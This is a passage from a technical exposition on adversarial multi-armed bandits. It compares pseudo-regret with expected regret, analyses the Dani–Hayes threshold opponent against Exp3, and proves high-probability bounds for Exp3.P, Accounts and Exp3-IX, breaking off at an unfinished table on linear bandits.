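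This answer to the "strange" definition works only if the matrix stays the same. Past picks may influence which column the opponent plays, but not the payoff for a given row and column. If a shop's discounts today change what customers will pay next month, the matrix changes, and low pseudo-regret no longer carries this guarantee. The game need not be zero-sum, though. Megiddo (1980) had pointed out in *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played by Non-Bayesian Players*, for results of this kind, that a player facing several others can still secure the amount they could guarantee in a single round if they knew the game.

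### Hannan consistency and the older strategies

Game theorists had studied a similar goal since the 1950s. It takes its name from James Hannan, whose 1957 paper dealt with a player who knows the payoff matrix and sees the opponent's moves. A strategy is *Hannan-consistent* if, against every opponent,

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T}{T} \le 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $R_T$ is the realised regret. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, describe this as having no regret in the long run for not having played some particular action all along, given the play of the others.

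Hannan consistency is in one way stronger than a bound on pseudo-regret. Good nights can offset bad ones in pseudo-regret, but a Hannan-consistent strategy has to succeed on almost every night, if the night goes on forever. The bound for Exp3 is therefore not enough to prove Hannan consistency, so Auer and colleagues used a variant of Exp3.P. Hannan consistency also secures the value v of an unknown zero-sum game. The argument above, without the expectations, shows that the gambler's long-run average loss is no higher than v with probability 1.

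In another way it is weaker, because it doesn't require average regret to fall at any particular rate. A strategy with a regret of T/ln T would qualify, since its average regret, 1/ln T, tends to zero. But after 100,000 rounds that average would still be about 0.09, and getting it down to 0.01 would take $e^{100}$ rounds, a number with 44 digits.

The earliest solutions to the unknown game converged slowly. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) credit Alfredo Baños with first considering the bandit problem without statistical assumptions, in 1968, and also cite Nimrod Megiddo's 1980 work. In Baños's game, one player knows only their own options and sees only their own losses, while the other knows everything. Baños proved that the first player can still bring their long-run average loss down to the value of the game with probability 1.

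The strategies Baños used keep the same mixture of arms for a whole block of rounds, and the blocks get longer over time. A good choice for two arms is blocks of 1, 4, 9, 16 rounds and so on. The player then changes the mixture only 66 times in 100,000 rounds, while Exp3 can adjust after every round. Auer and colleagues call the strategies of Baños and Megiddo "extremely inefficient". Their own 1995 bound on average regret, which falls as $T^{-1/3}$, already converged much faster.

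Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that Baños's problem is exactly the bandit problem with a non-oblivious opponent, although it took a long time for anyone to recognise it as a bandit problem. Opponents that react to past play had therefore been studied 27 years before the rigged casino paper.

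## An opponent that steers by the gambler's probabilities

Almost everything in the 2002 paper on Exp3 concerns rewards fixed before the game starts. Auer and colleagues need an opponent that reacts to past draws only near the end, when they turn to repeated games. They left the reader the "easy but lengthy task" of checking that all their results still hold against such an opponent.

Against an opponent that reacts, the theorem on Exp3 could be about either pseudo-regret or expected regret, and for expected regret the check fails. Write $R_j$ for the gambler's total loss minus the total loss of arm j in one game. Then

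$$\text{pseudo-regret} = \max_j \mathbb{E}[R_j], \qquad \text{expected regret} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_j R_j\bigr].$$

In 2006 Dani and Hayes pointed out that Exp3's bound of order $\sqrt T$ holds for the first quantity, although the 2002 paper had claimed it for the second. They also built an opponent that makes the second much larger.

The ambiguity goes back to the 1995 rigged casino paper. In its introduction, Auer and colleagues remarked that the expected maximum is typically much larger than the maximal expectation, but they formally defined regret using the maximal expectation.

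### The threshold rule

Dani and Hayes's opponent needs only two arms. Before each round it computes p, the probability that Exp3 will draw arm 1. It fixes a threshold α before the game and then follows one rule:

- if p < α, arm 2 costs 1 and arm 1 costs nothing;
- if p ≥ α, arm 1 costs 1 and arm 2 costs nothing.

(If there are more arms, the others always cost 1.)

This rule always pushes p towards α. Exp3 does not change its weights after a loss of 0, and it lowers the weight of the drawn arm after a loss of 1. Below the threshold, the gambler can lose only on arm 2, so p can only rise, while at or above the threshold p can only fall. The size of each move depends only on the current weights, so p goes through the same values in the same order in every game, and only the time it stays at each value is random.

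Suppose the gambler uses the version of Exp3 with forced exploration and sets both the exploration rate γ and the learning rate η to $T^{-1/2}$. Rates of this order keep the expected regret at order $\sqrt T$ against any oblivious opponent. The adaptive opponent sets α = 3γ. In a game of 1,000,000 rounds, γ and η are both 0.001 and α is 0.003.

### One cycle around the threshold

When p reaches 0.003, the opponent starts assigning a loss of 1 to arm 1. In 997 rounds out of 1,000, the gambler draws arm 2, loses nothing and leaves p unchanged. The gambler waits 1/α ≈ 333 rounds on average to draw arm 1, but it could easily take 20 rounds or 1,000. When that happens, the gambler loses 1 and Exp3 estimates the loss as 1/0.003 ≈ 333. This multiplies the weight of arm 1 by $e^{-0.001 \times 333} \approx 0.72$, and p drops to about 0.0023.

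The opponent now assigns a loss of 1 to arm 2. The gambler draws arm 2 in nearly every round and loses 1 each time, but the estimated loss is barely above 1, so each update multiplies the weight of arm 2 by only about 0.999. It takes about 333 of these updates to bring p back to 0.003, where the next cycle begins.

| | While arm 1 costs 1 | While arm 2 costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of drawing arm 1 | 0.003 | rises from 0.0023 to 0.003 |
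| Average length in rounds | 333 | 333 |
| Standard deviation of the length | 333 | about 1 |
| Gambler's loss | 1 | about 333 |
| Added to arm 1's total | the length of the phase | 0 |
| Added to arm 2's total | 0 | the length of the phase |

In each cycle the gambler's total and arm 2's total both grow by about 333, with hardly any variation. Arm 1's total also grows by about 333 on average, but the actual amount is as variable as the wait. (Dani and Hayes swap the two arms when they list these losses. The table follows the opponent's rule as they state it.)

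One cycle takes about 2/α rounds, so a game has about αT/2 of them, or 1,500 in the example. The waits are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_1) \approx \frac{\alpha T}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\alpha^2} = \frac{T}{2\alpha}.$$

The standard deviation of $R_1$ is therefore about 12,900 in the example, while that of $R_2$ is only about 40. Over the whole game, both means are only of order αT, the same order as $\sqrt T$, because the gains and losses against either arm nearly cancel on average within each cycle.

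Exp3 cannot correct for this variation because each draw of arm 1 adds 333 to that arm's estimated total loss, whether the arm's loss had been 1 for 20 rounds or for 1,000. If many of the waits happen to be short, arm 1's true total loss is much lower than the estimate.

### From variance to expected regret

In some games the waits are long, and arm 1 ends up costing perhaps 10,000 more than the gambler paid. This does nothing to reduce the regret, because arm 2 is then the better arm and the gambler has only matched it. In other games the waits are short, arm 1 costs 10,000 less than the gambler paid, and the regret is the full 10,000. The expected regret is therefore roughly the average of $R_1$ with all negative values replaced by 0. For a normal distribution centred on 0, that average is about 0.4 standard deviations. With $\alpha = 3T^{-1/2}$,

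$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(R_1, R_2)\bigr] \approx 0.4\sqrt{\frac{T}{2\alpha}} = 0.4\sqrt{\frac{T^{3/2}}{6}} \approx 0.16\,T^{3/4}.$$

In 2002, Auer and colleagues had already estimated the variance of Exp3's total reward at about $T^{3/2}$ and warned that the regret might therefore be as large as $T^{3/4}$. Against a fixed table, unusually high and unusually low losses offset each other when averaged over games. The threshold opponent prevents this, because whenever arm 1 does badly the comparison switches to arm 2.

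The formula leaves out the start of the game, when p starts at 1/2 and takes about 6,000 rounds to fall to 0.003. Arm 1 has a loss of 1 in all of those rounds, so it begins the first cycle far behind. This handicap grows only like $\sqrt T \ln T$, so it is negligible in very long games, but not in a game of a million rounds. A rough calculation that includes it gives the following values.

| Measure | Value for 1,000,000 rounds | Growth |
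|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-regret | about 900 | $\sqrt T$ |
| Expected regret | about 3,500 | $T^{3/4}$ |
| Policy regret | about 498,000 | $T$ |

Policy regret is so large because the gambler incurs a loss in about half of all rounds, while a player who always chose arm 2 would never incur one. Given that player's history of zero losses, Exp3 would still give arm 1 a probability of 1/2, so the opponent would assign a loss to arm 1 in every round.

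### Other settings of Exp3

The gambler could try to avoid this by exploring more, since a larger γ keeps the probabilities away from 0 and makes the estimates less noisy. With α proportional to γ, the variation in $R_1$ is of order $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$, which shrinks as γ grows.

But exploration also adds to the gambler's loss. If γ is above $T^{-1/3}$, the opponent can choose α so low that p never falls below it. Arm 1 then has a loss of 1 in every round and arm 2 a loss of 0, but with two arms the gambler still draws arm 1 at least γT/2 times on average. The two kinds of damage, $\sqrt{T/\gamma}$ and γT, both equal $T^{2/3}$ when $\gamma = T^{-1/3}$.

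Exploring less does not help either. If the gambler does no forced exploration, the opponent can set α = 3η. Each draw of arm 1 near the threshold still multiplies that arm's weight by 0.72, and the cycle is much the same. So this version of Exp3, whose pseudo-regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$, also has an expected regret of order $T^{3/4}$ against this opponent.

Dani and Hayes's general theorem is that for any number of arms K ≥ 2 and any γ and η, which may depend on T, some adaptive opponent makes Exp3's expected regret at least order $T^{2/3}$. This lower bound matches the growth in T of the best upper bound then known for adaptive opponents, which Dani and Hayes credit to Auer and colleagues.

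The published proof is only a sketch. It works through the case where γ and η are of order $T^{-1/2}$, with the claim that analogous arguments cover the rest. It also fixes the number of cycles instead of the number of rounds, $T$. This simplification is harmless because the standard deviation of $R_1$ is the same to leading order when $T$ is fixed and the number of cycles varies. Omitting the other combinations of γ and η matters more, because the reader has to find a suitable threshold for each.

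The theorem is only about Exp3. In the same paper, Dani and Hayes present another strategy, Accounts, whose expected regret is of order $\sqrt T$ against every adaptive opponent.

### The mean of a maximum

The two measures differ because the mean of a maximum can exceed the maximum of the means. Suppose $R_1$ is 100 or −100 with equal probability and $R_2$ is always 0. Both means are 0, but the larger of $R_1$ and $R_2$ is 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 50.

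This cannot happen with a fixed table of losses. The difference $R_1 - R_2$ is arm 2's total minus arm 1's, which the gambler's draws cannot change. The same arm is therefore best in every game, and a run of bad luck raises $R_1$ and $R_2$ by the same amount. An adaptive opponent can make the arms' totals, and therefore which arm is best, depend on the draws.

The variances also limit how large the gap can be. In any single game, the largest deviation of an $R_j$ from its mean is at most the square root of the sum of all the squared deviations. Taking averages gives

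$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_j R_j\bigr] \le \max_j \mathbb{E}[R_j] + \sqrt{\sum_j \operatorname{Var}(R_j)}.$$

A strategy with low pseudo-regret can therefore have high expected regret only if at least one of these variances is large.

McMahan and Blum had noticed the gap two years before Dani and Hayes. Their paper, *Online Geometric Optimization in the Bandit Setting Against an Adaptive Adversary*, gives an extreme example adapted from the rigged casino paper. The gambler picks one of the K arms uniformly at random in every round. All arms are free in round 1. After that, the arm the gambler picked in round 1 stays free, and every other arm costs 1.

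The gambler's expected total loss is (1 − 1/K)(T − 1). An arm chosen in advance has a 1/K chance of being the one with zero loss, so its expected total loss is also (1 − 1/K)(T − 1), and the pseudo-regret is 0. But every game has an arm with zero total loss, so the expected regret equals the gambler's expected total loss, which is about 90,000 with 10 arms and 100,000 rounds.

An oblivious opponent could harm this gambler just as much by giving one arm zero loss from the start, and pseudo-regret would then also be about 90,000. So McMahan and Blum's example shows that pseudo-regret can fail to reflect very poor performance, but not that reacting to the gambler makes an opponent more dangerous. The threshold opponent shows both, since no oblivious opponent can force more than order $\sqrt T$ regret on Exp3 with the same settings.

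McMahan and Blum also explain why a gambler who sees all the losses is safe from this kind of steering. They call a strategy *self-oblivious* if its probabilities depend only on past losses, not on its own past draws. Hedge is self-oblivious in the full-information game, but Exp3 is not, because its estimates depend on which arms it drew.

Against a self-oblivious strategy, one can turn any adaptive opponent into an oblivious one that causes at least as much expected regret. Suppose the opponent has fixed its losses for the first k rounds. The gambler's probabilities for round k + 1 are then fixed too, whatever actions the gambler drew. The opponent may still let its losses in round k + 1 depend on those draws, but the expected regret is an average over its possible choices, and at least one choice causes at least as much regret as the average. The opponent can commit to that choice in advance,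 and the same argument applies to each later round until the whole table of losses is fixed.

### When the difference matters

Many papers still prove only pseudo-regret bounds, and are explicit about it. For example, *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) reduces Exp3's average computing time per round to a constant, regardless of the number of arms. It allows the opponent to use the whole history of picks and observed losses, and its stated goal is to minimise pseudo-regret. The threshold opponent doesn't contradict a pseudo-regret bound.

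*Efficient Online-Bandit Strategies for Minimax Learning Problems* (2021) explains that low pseudo-regret is enough to secure the value of an unknown zero-sum game on average, but not to solve such a game by letting two bandit strategies play each other. Each strategy is then an adaptive opponent to the other. The average play of both sides serves as an approximate solution, which is judged by how much either side could still gain by switching to its best reply.

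If both expected regrets are low, this possible gain is small on average. If only the pseudo-regrets are low, the guarantee applies to the mixtures averaged over all possible runs, and the mixtures from a single run may be far from a solution.

Another way to close the gap is to restrict the opponent. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) derives bounds on expected regret from known bounds on pseudo-regret by assuming "controlled adaptivity", which limits how far past play can shift the losses. Under this assumption, the two measures differ by at most order $\sqrt T$. Any assumption that guarantees this must exclude the threshold opponent, at least when the gambler plays Exp3.

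## Strategies that keep regret low with high probability

Exp3 does badly against the threshold opponent because its loss estimates for rarely drawn arms are noisy. If an arm is drawn with probability $p$, the variance of its estimate can be as high as $1/p$ in a single round. Without forced exploration, $p$ can fall so low that one unlucky draw ruins Exp3's play in all later rounds. On some fixed tables of losses, Exp3's regret is proportional to $T$ with constant probability. Its average regret stays at order $\sqrt T$ only because in other runs the gambler beats every arm by a wide margin.

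A gambler who wants low regret in nearly every game has to limit the noise in the loss estimates for all K arms at once, since any of them may turn out to be the best. Exp3.P does this by giving rarely drawn arms a bonus, Accounts by stopping their probabilities from falling too fast, and Exp3-IX by shrinking their estimated losses. Each strategy has a bound on realised regret that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

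### Why such a bound also limits expected regret

Realised regret already compares the gambler with the best arm of each game, so it does not matter that an adaptive opponent can make the best arm depend on the draws. Suppose a strategy guarantees, for every δ between 0 and 1, that

$$R_T \le A + B \ln\frac{1}{\delta} \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

Put $\delta = e^{-x}$. The regret then exceeds $A + Bx$ with probability at most $e^{-x}$, and adding up these chances over all x gives

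$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le A + B\int_0^\infty e^{-x}\,dx = A + B.$$

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use this argument to bound the expected regret of Exp3.P against adaptive opponents. The argument requires one strategy that works for every δ. If the gambler has to fix δ before the game, a cruder argument still works. Regret never exceeds T, so the games in which the bound fails add at most δT to the expected regret. Setting δ = 1/T limits this addition to 1 but introduces a ln T into the bound.

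### Exp3.P: a bonus for rarely drawn arms

Exp3.P works with rewards, $r_t(i) = 1 - \ell_t(i)$. In the simplified version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse, the gambler keeps an estimated total reward $\tilde G(i)$ for each arm and plays round $t$ as follows.

1. Draw an arm $X_t$ as in Exp3 with forced exploration: with probability γ at random from all K arms, and otherwise in proportion to the weights $e^{\eta \tilde G_{t-1}(i)}$.
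2. Estimate the rewards of all arms by
$$\tilde r_t(i) = \begin{cases} \bigl(r_t(i) + \beta\bigr)/p_t(i) & \text{if } i = X_t, \\ \beta/p_t(i) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$
3. Add the estimates to the totals.

The only addition is the bonus β/p, which every arm receives in every round whether or not the gambler draws it. With 10 arms, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, β is about 0.0026. An arm with probability 0.1 then gets a bonus of 0.026 per round, and an arm with probability 0.01 gets 0.26.

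The bonus has this form because the variance of the ordinary estimate is at most 1/p, so the bonus is at least β times the variance. An arm therefore collects more bonus exactly when its estimate is less reliable. The key inequality is that for each arm, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sum_t r_t(i) \le \sum_t \tilde r_t(i) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

The estimated total is almost never far below the true total. It can be far above, but that does less harm, because the gambler draws an arm more often when it looks too good, and the bonus shrinks as the probability p of drawing that arm rises.

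Averaged over the gambler's own probabilities, the bonuses come to βK per round, so they can cost the gambler about βKT in the whole game. A small β saves on this but makes ln(1/δ)/β large. To cover all K arms, one replaces δ by δ/K, and the two terms balance at $\beta = \sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/(KT)}$. With suitable η and γ, the gambler then has

$$R_T \le 5.15\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, which is about 13,500 in the example. With $\beta = \sqrt{\ln K/(KT)}$ instead, the same strategy works for every δ, and its expected regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{KT\ln K} + \sqrt{KT/\ln K}$, or about 8,500.

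The original Exp3.P of Auer and colleagues uses a bonus of $\alpha/(p\sqrt{KT})$ with $\alpha = 2\sqrt{\ln(KT/\delta)}$, roughly three times as large in this example. Their 2002 theorem gives

$$R_T \le 4\sqrt{KT\ln\frac{KT}{\delta}} + 4\sqrt{\tfrac53 KT\ln K} + 8\ln\frac{KT}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, or about 25,200. The extra T inside the logarithm comes from a step in the proof where a scaling factor changes from round to round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's constant β avoids it.

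Exp3.P still needs forced exploration to keep its estimates small enough for the proof to work. In the example γ is about 0.016, so the gambler picks an arm uniformly at random in about 1,600 rounds. If one arm always has loss 0 and the other nine always have loss 1, these random picks add about 1,430 to the gambler's total loss, however quickly the gambler finds the good arm.

### Accounts: a floor that falls as the arm falls behind

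Dani and Hayes replace the fixed exploration rate with a floor for each arm that starts high and falls over time. The gambler keeps two totals per arm, an estimated loss $\hat L(i)$ and an account $A(i)$, both starting at 0.

1. Compute probabilities $p_t(i)$ from the totals $\hat L$ as in Exp3, with $\eta = \sqrt{\ln K/(KT)}$.
2. Draw an arm $X_t$ and pay its loss $\ell_t(X_t)$.
3. Compare the arm's probability with its floor
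$$g(A) = \max\left\{\eta,\ \frac{1}{K(1 + A/\theta)^{3/2}}\right\}, \qquad \theta = \sqrt{KT\ln K}.$$
4. If the probability is at or above the floor, add $\ell_t(X_t)/p_t(X_t)$ to the arm's estimated loss. If it is below, add the same amount to the arm's account instead.

Adding a loss to an arm's account lowers the arm's floor but doesn't change its probability. With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, θ is about 1,517, and each arm's probability and floor both start at 0.1. The first loss on an arm pushes its probability just below the floor, so its next loss goes into the account. The floor falls to 0.05 when the account reaches about 890, and to its minimum of 0.0015 at about 23,200.

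An arm's account grows on average by the arm's true loss in each round that it spends below its floor. Dani and Hayes describe the balance as "negative regret": the arm has already fallen behind the gambler by roughly that amount, so the gambler can afford an error of the same size later. Their proof splits the regret against arm j into

$$R_j \le (Y_j - A_j) + D_j + \theta,$$

where $Y_j$ is the accumulated effect of chance, $A_j$ is the final balance and $D_j$ is what the gambler loses on average by holding probabilities up and by reacting to noisy estimates.

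The key inequality is that $Y_j - A_j$ rarely exceeds a moderate multiple of θ. The standard deviation of $Y_j$ is at most of order $\sqrt{T/g}$, where g is the arm's final floor. Ignoring constants, this is about 1,000 for an arm whose floor is still 0.1, which is small enough for θ to cover. For an arm at the minimum floor it is about 8,100, but the account then holds at least 23,200, because the gambler lowers an arm's floor only after its account is large enough to cover the extra noise.

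The exponent 3/2 is a compromise. With a general exponent s, the floor falls like $A^{-s}$ and the standard deviation grows like $A^{s/2}$, which is slower than the account itself only if s < 2. Meanwhile, drawing bad arms too often costs at most about

$$K\int_0^\infty \frac{dx}{K(1+x/\theta)^s} = \frac{\theta}{s-1},$$

which is finite only if s > 1. Dani and Hayes accordingly remark that any exponent strictly between 1 and 2 is enough for an expected regret of order $\sqrt T$.

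Their theorem is that for every α > 1,

$$\Pr\left(R_T \ge (\alpha + 7)\sqrt{KT\ln K}\right) \le 1000K\sqrt{\alpha}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt\alpha\,\ln K}{8}\right),$$

and hence the expected regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ against every adaptive opponent. The constants are very large. To bring the right-hand side down to 0.01 with ten arms, α must be about 3,900, and the bound is then smaller than T only in games of more than about 350 million rounds. Dani and Hayes say that they did not try to make the constants tight.

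### Exp3-IX: estimates that lean low

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that the gambler needs neither a floor nor forced exploration. Exp3-IX is Exp3 with one change, a small constant c added to the denominator of the estimate:

$$\tilde\ell_t(i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i) + c} & \text{if } i = X_t, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Neu recommends c = η/2, half the learning rate.

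IX stands for "implicit exploration", a technique that Kocák, Neu, Valko and Munos had introduced a year earlier for games in which the gambler also sees the losses of some arms it did not draw. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes it as "merely pretending to explore". Implicit exploration changes the loss estimates directly, whereas forced exploration controls them by changing the probabilities of drawing each arm.

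Here is one update with η = 0.00215 and c = 0.00107, the settings for 10 arms and 100,000 rounds. The gambler has just drawn an arm and incurred a loss of 1. The first two columns of numbers are for an arm with probability 0.01, and the last two are for an arm with probability 0.0001.

| | Exp3, p = 0.01 | Exp3-IX, p = 0.01 | Exp3, p = 0.0001 | Exp3-IX, p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss | 100 | 90.3 | 10,000 | 853 |
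| Factor on the arm's weight | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.0000000005 | 0.16 |
| Average estimate before the draw | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the estimate | 99 | 81 | 9,999 | 73 |

At p = 0.01 the strategies hardly differ, with the arm's probability falling to 0.0081 under Exp3 and 0.0083 under Exp3-IX. At p = 0.0001, a single draw under Exp3 practically eliminates the arm, even if it is about to become the best one. Exp3-IX prevents this because no estimate exceeds 1/c, so no draw can multiply a weight by less than $e^{-\eta/c} = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$.

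This estimate is biased. For an arm with loss ℓ, its average is ℓp/(p + c), which is too low by ℓc/(p + c). When the loss is 1 and p is well above c, the bias is close to c/p, the same form as the bonus in Exp3.P. Both strategies make rarely played arms look better than the evidence supports.

### Proof of the bound for Exp3-IX

Set c = η/2, and let $\hat\ell_t(i)$ again be the ordinary Exp3 estimate. The proof is Neu's, with the two parameters merged into one.

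**Step 1: reduce regret to errors in the estimates.** The first part of the proof for Exp3 works for any non-negative estimates. For every arm j and in every possible run of the game,

$$\sum_t\sum_i p_t(i)\tilde\ell_t(i) - \sum_t \tilde\ell_t(j) \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t\sum_i p_t(i)\tilde\ell_t(i)^2.$$

Only the drawn arm has a non-zero estimate, and for that arm $(p + \eta/2)\tilde\ell = \ell$. The inner sum on the left is therefore $\ell_t(X_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i\tilde\ell_t(i)$. On the right, $p\tilde\ell \le 1$, so the inner sum is at most $\sum_i\tilde\ell_t(i)$. Rearranging and subtracting the true total of arm j gives

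$$\sum_t \ell_t(X_t) - \sum_t \ell_t(j) \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \sum_t\bigl(\tilde\ell_t(j) - \ell_t(j)\bigr) + \eta\sum_t\sum_i \tilde\ell_t(i).$$

The last two terms are large only if the estimates are too *high*. This is why it helps to bias them downwards.

**Step 2: one round.** For every $z \ge 0$, $\frac{z}{1+z/2} \le \ln(1+z)$. Let $z = \eta\ell_t(i)/p_t(i)$. Since $\ell_t(i) \le 1$, a drawn arm has

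$$\eta\tilde\ell_t(i) = \frac{\eta\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)+\eta/2} \le \frac{\eta\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)+\eta\ell_t(i)/2} = \frac{z}{1+z/2} \le \ln\bigl(1+\eta\hat\ell_t(i)\bigr),$$

and for an arm not drawn both ends are 0. So $e^{\eta\tilde\ell_t(i)} \le 1 + \eta\hat\ell_t(i)$. For the arm with p = 0.01 in the table, the two sides are 1.2138 and 1.2146.

Now average over the current draw, given the past. As in the proof for Exp3, the ordinary estimate is then correct on average, however the opponent chose the loss, so

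$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\eta\tilde\ell_t(i)} \mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}\right] \le 1 + \eta\ell_t(i) \le e^{\eta\ell_t(i)}.$$

Dividing by the right-hand side shows that $e^{\eta(\tilde\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(i))}$ has a conditional mean of at most 1. Exp3's estimates do not have this property. For an arm with p = 0.0001 and a loss of 1, the corresponding mean would be about 209,000.

**Step 3: the whole game.** Define

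$$Z_t = \exp\left(\eta\sum_{s=1}^t\bigl(\tilde\ell_s(i)-\ell_s(i)\bigr)\right), \qquad Z_0 = 1.$$

Each round multiplies $Z$ by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1, so $Z$ is a supermartingale. It behaves like the fortune of someone who places only fair or unfavourable bets. This step holds even against an adaptive opponent, who may look at $Z$ after each round and choose the next bet, because no way of choosing among such bets makes the fortune grow on average. So $\mathbb{E}[Z_T] \le 1$.

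By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ′ with probability at most δ′. Taking logarithms, for each fixed arm i,

$$\sum_t\bigl(\tilde\ell_t(i)-\ell_t(i)\bigr) \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{\eta} \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta'.$$

The same argument works for the sum over all arms because only one estimate per round is non-zero, which gives $\exp(\eta\sum_i\tilde\ell_t(i)) \le 1+\eta\sum_i\hat\ell_t(i)$.

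**Step 4: all arms at once.** Step 3 covers only one arm named in advance, so use it for each of the K arms with δ′ = δ/(2K), and once for the sum over all arms with δ′ = δ/2. The chance that at least one of these K + 1 statements fails is at most

$$K\cdot\frac{\delta}{2K} + \frac{\delta}{2} = \delta.$$

In all other games, every arm's estimated total exceeds its true total by at most ln(2K/δ)/η, including whichever arm the opponent has made the best. The K inside the logarithm comes from the union bound over arms. Bacchiocchi and colleagues proved in 2026 that an adaptive opponent can force this dependence on K.

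**Step 5: add up.** The true losses of all arms together are at most KT, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\eta} + \eta KT + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(KT)}$ this becomes

$$R_T \le 2\sqrt{2KT\ln K} + \left(\sqrt{\frac{KT}{2\ln K}} + 1\right)\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Neu states the theorem with $\sqrt{2KT/\ln K}$ in the bracket, twice what the proof requires. Since η does not depend on δ, the bound holds for every δ, and integrating it gives

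$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le 2\sqrt{2KT\ln K} + (1+\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\frac{KT}{2\ln K}}+1\right).$$

This is about 5,100 for 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, and about 54,000 for two arms and 100 million rounds, against any opponent. By the earlier rough calculation for the threshold opponent, Exp3 with forced exploration would have an expected regret of more than 120,000 in the second case.

The proof needs only the inequality $\eta\tilde\ell \le \ln(1+\eta\hat\ell)$ from step 2 and the bounds in step 1. Neu points out that the gambler could therefore use $\ln(1+\eta\hat\ell)/\eta$ itself as the estimate.

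### Comparing the strategies, and who was first

The table gives the regret that each bound allows in all but 1% of games, with 10 arms and 100,000 rounds.

| Strategy | Analysis | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3.P | Auer and colleagues, 2002 | 25,200 |
| Accounts | Dani and Hayes, 2006 | more than 100,000 |
| Exp3.P | Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012 | 13,500 |
| Exp3-IX | Neu, 2015, as stated | 9,200 |
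| Exp3-IX | the proof above | 6,800 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual regret may be much lower. Neu also compared strategies by simulation, in a game with ten arms and a million rounds. Eight arms had a loss of 1 with probability 0.5, and a ninth with probability 0.4. The tenth arm's probability started at 0.6 and dropped to 0.1 halfway through, so a gambler who had stopped picking it had to notice the change. Over 50 runs at each of many learning rates, Exp3-IX did much better than Exp3.P and was less sensitive than Exp3 to the choice of learning rate. The losses did not react to the gambler's picks, so the simulation gives little evidence about how these strategies perform against adaptive opponents.

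In several of Neu's experiments, Exp3-IX drew every arm roughly $\sqrt T$ times, although nothing in the strategy forces it to. Neu left open whether every near-optimal strategy must draw each arm about that often.

The high-probability rate of $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithm, is due to Auer and colleagues. The 2002 journal version of their rigged casino paper contains a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT/\delta)}$ for Exp3.P. Dani and Hayes cite this version, but they report that the best high-probability bound before theirs was of order $T^{2/3}$, even for oblivious opponents, citing the 1995 paper and a longer draft of it from 1998.

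Their theorem assumes a fixed table of rewards, but its proof averages only over the current draw and holds the past fixed, as in step 2 above, so it also applies to adaptive opponents. The check that Auer and colleagues left to the reader therefore succeeds for Exp3.P. Zimmert and Lattimore (2022), in *Return of the bias*, also credit the 2002 paper with a high-probability bound that covers adaptive opponents.

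Dani and Hayes improved on the 2002 bound in one respect. With δ = 1/T, that bound implies expected regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$, while Accounts achieves $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, without the ln T term.

In 2002, Auer and colleagues proved a high-probability bound for a strategy that does not need to know the number of rounds, T, so Neu's claim to the first such bounds is incorrect. The earlier strategy restarts Exp3.P each time the game outlasts its guess for T, doubling the guess. Its bound has such large constants that it exceeds 100,000 for a game of 100,000 rounds. Neu's strategy uses a learning rate that falls over time instead of restarts, and its bound for the same game is about 13,100.

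### Very large sets of choices

A driver who picks a route through a city every morning faces a bandit problem, but the number of routes K can be so large that a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ is useless. Routes share roads, so the driver can learn about one route by taking another. In a *linear bandit*, each choice is a vector x with d coordinates, the opponent picks a hidden vector y, and the gambler's loss is the product $x\cdot y$, which is all the gambler sees. For the driver, d is the number of roads, x marks the roads on the route and y lists their delays.

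In 2004, McMahan and Blum gave a strategy for this problem against adaptive opponents, with regret of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor and a power of $d$. In 2008, Bartlett, Dani and colleagues used the optimistic estimates of Exp3.P to achieve regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ with high probability (*High-Probability Regret Bounds for Bandit Online Linear Optimization*). Their strategy keeps a weight for every choice, which is impractical when there are billions of choices.

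Doing better is hard because the proofs for ordinary bandits rely on estimates that are never negative. In a linear bandit, one observation changes the estimates for many choices, some upwards and some downwards. *Bias no more* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gave the first general polynomial-time strategy with a high-probability bound. The strategy keeps the estimates unbiased and controls the noise by raising the learning rate during the game.

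Zimmert and Lattimore returned to biased estimates and reduced the regret to order $d\sqrt{T\ln(T/\delta)}$. Apart from logarithms, this matches the best possible rate against oblivious opponents, but they know of no efficient way to run the strategy. They also give an efficient strategy whose regret bound is larger by a factor of d. For a finite set of k choices, they prove a bound of order $\sqrt{dT\ln(k/\delta)}$, with a running time that grows with k.

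The table leaves out logarithms. All of its bounds hold with high probability against adaptive opponents.

| Work | Choices | Regret | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
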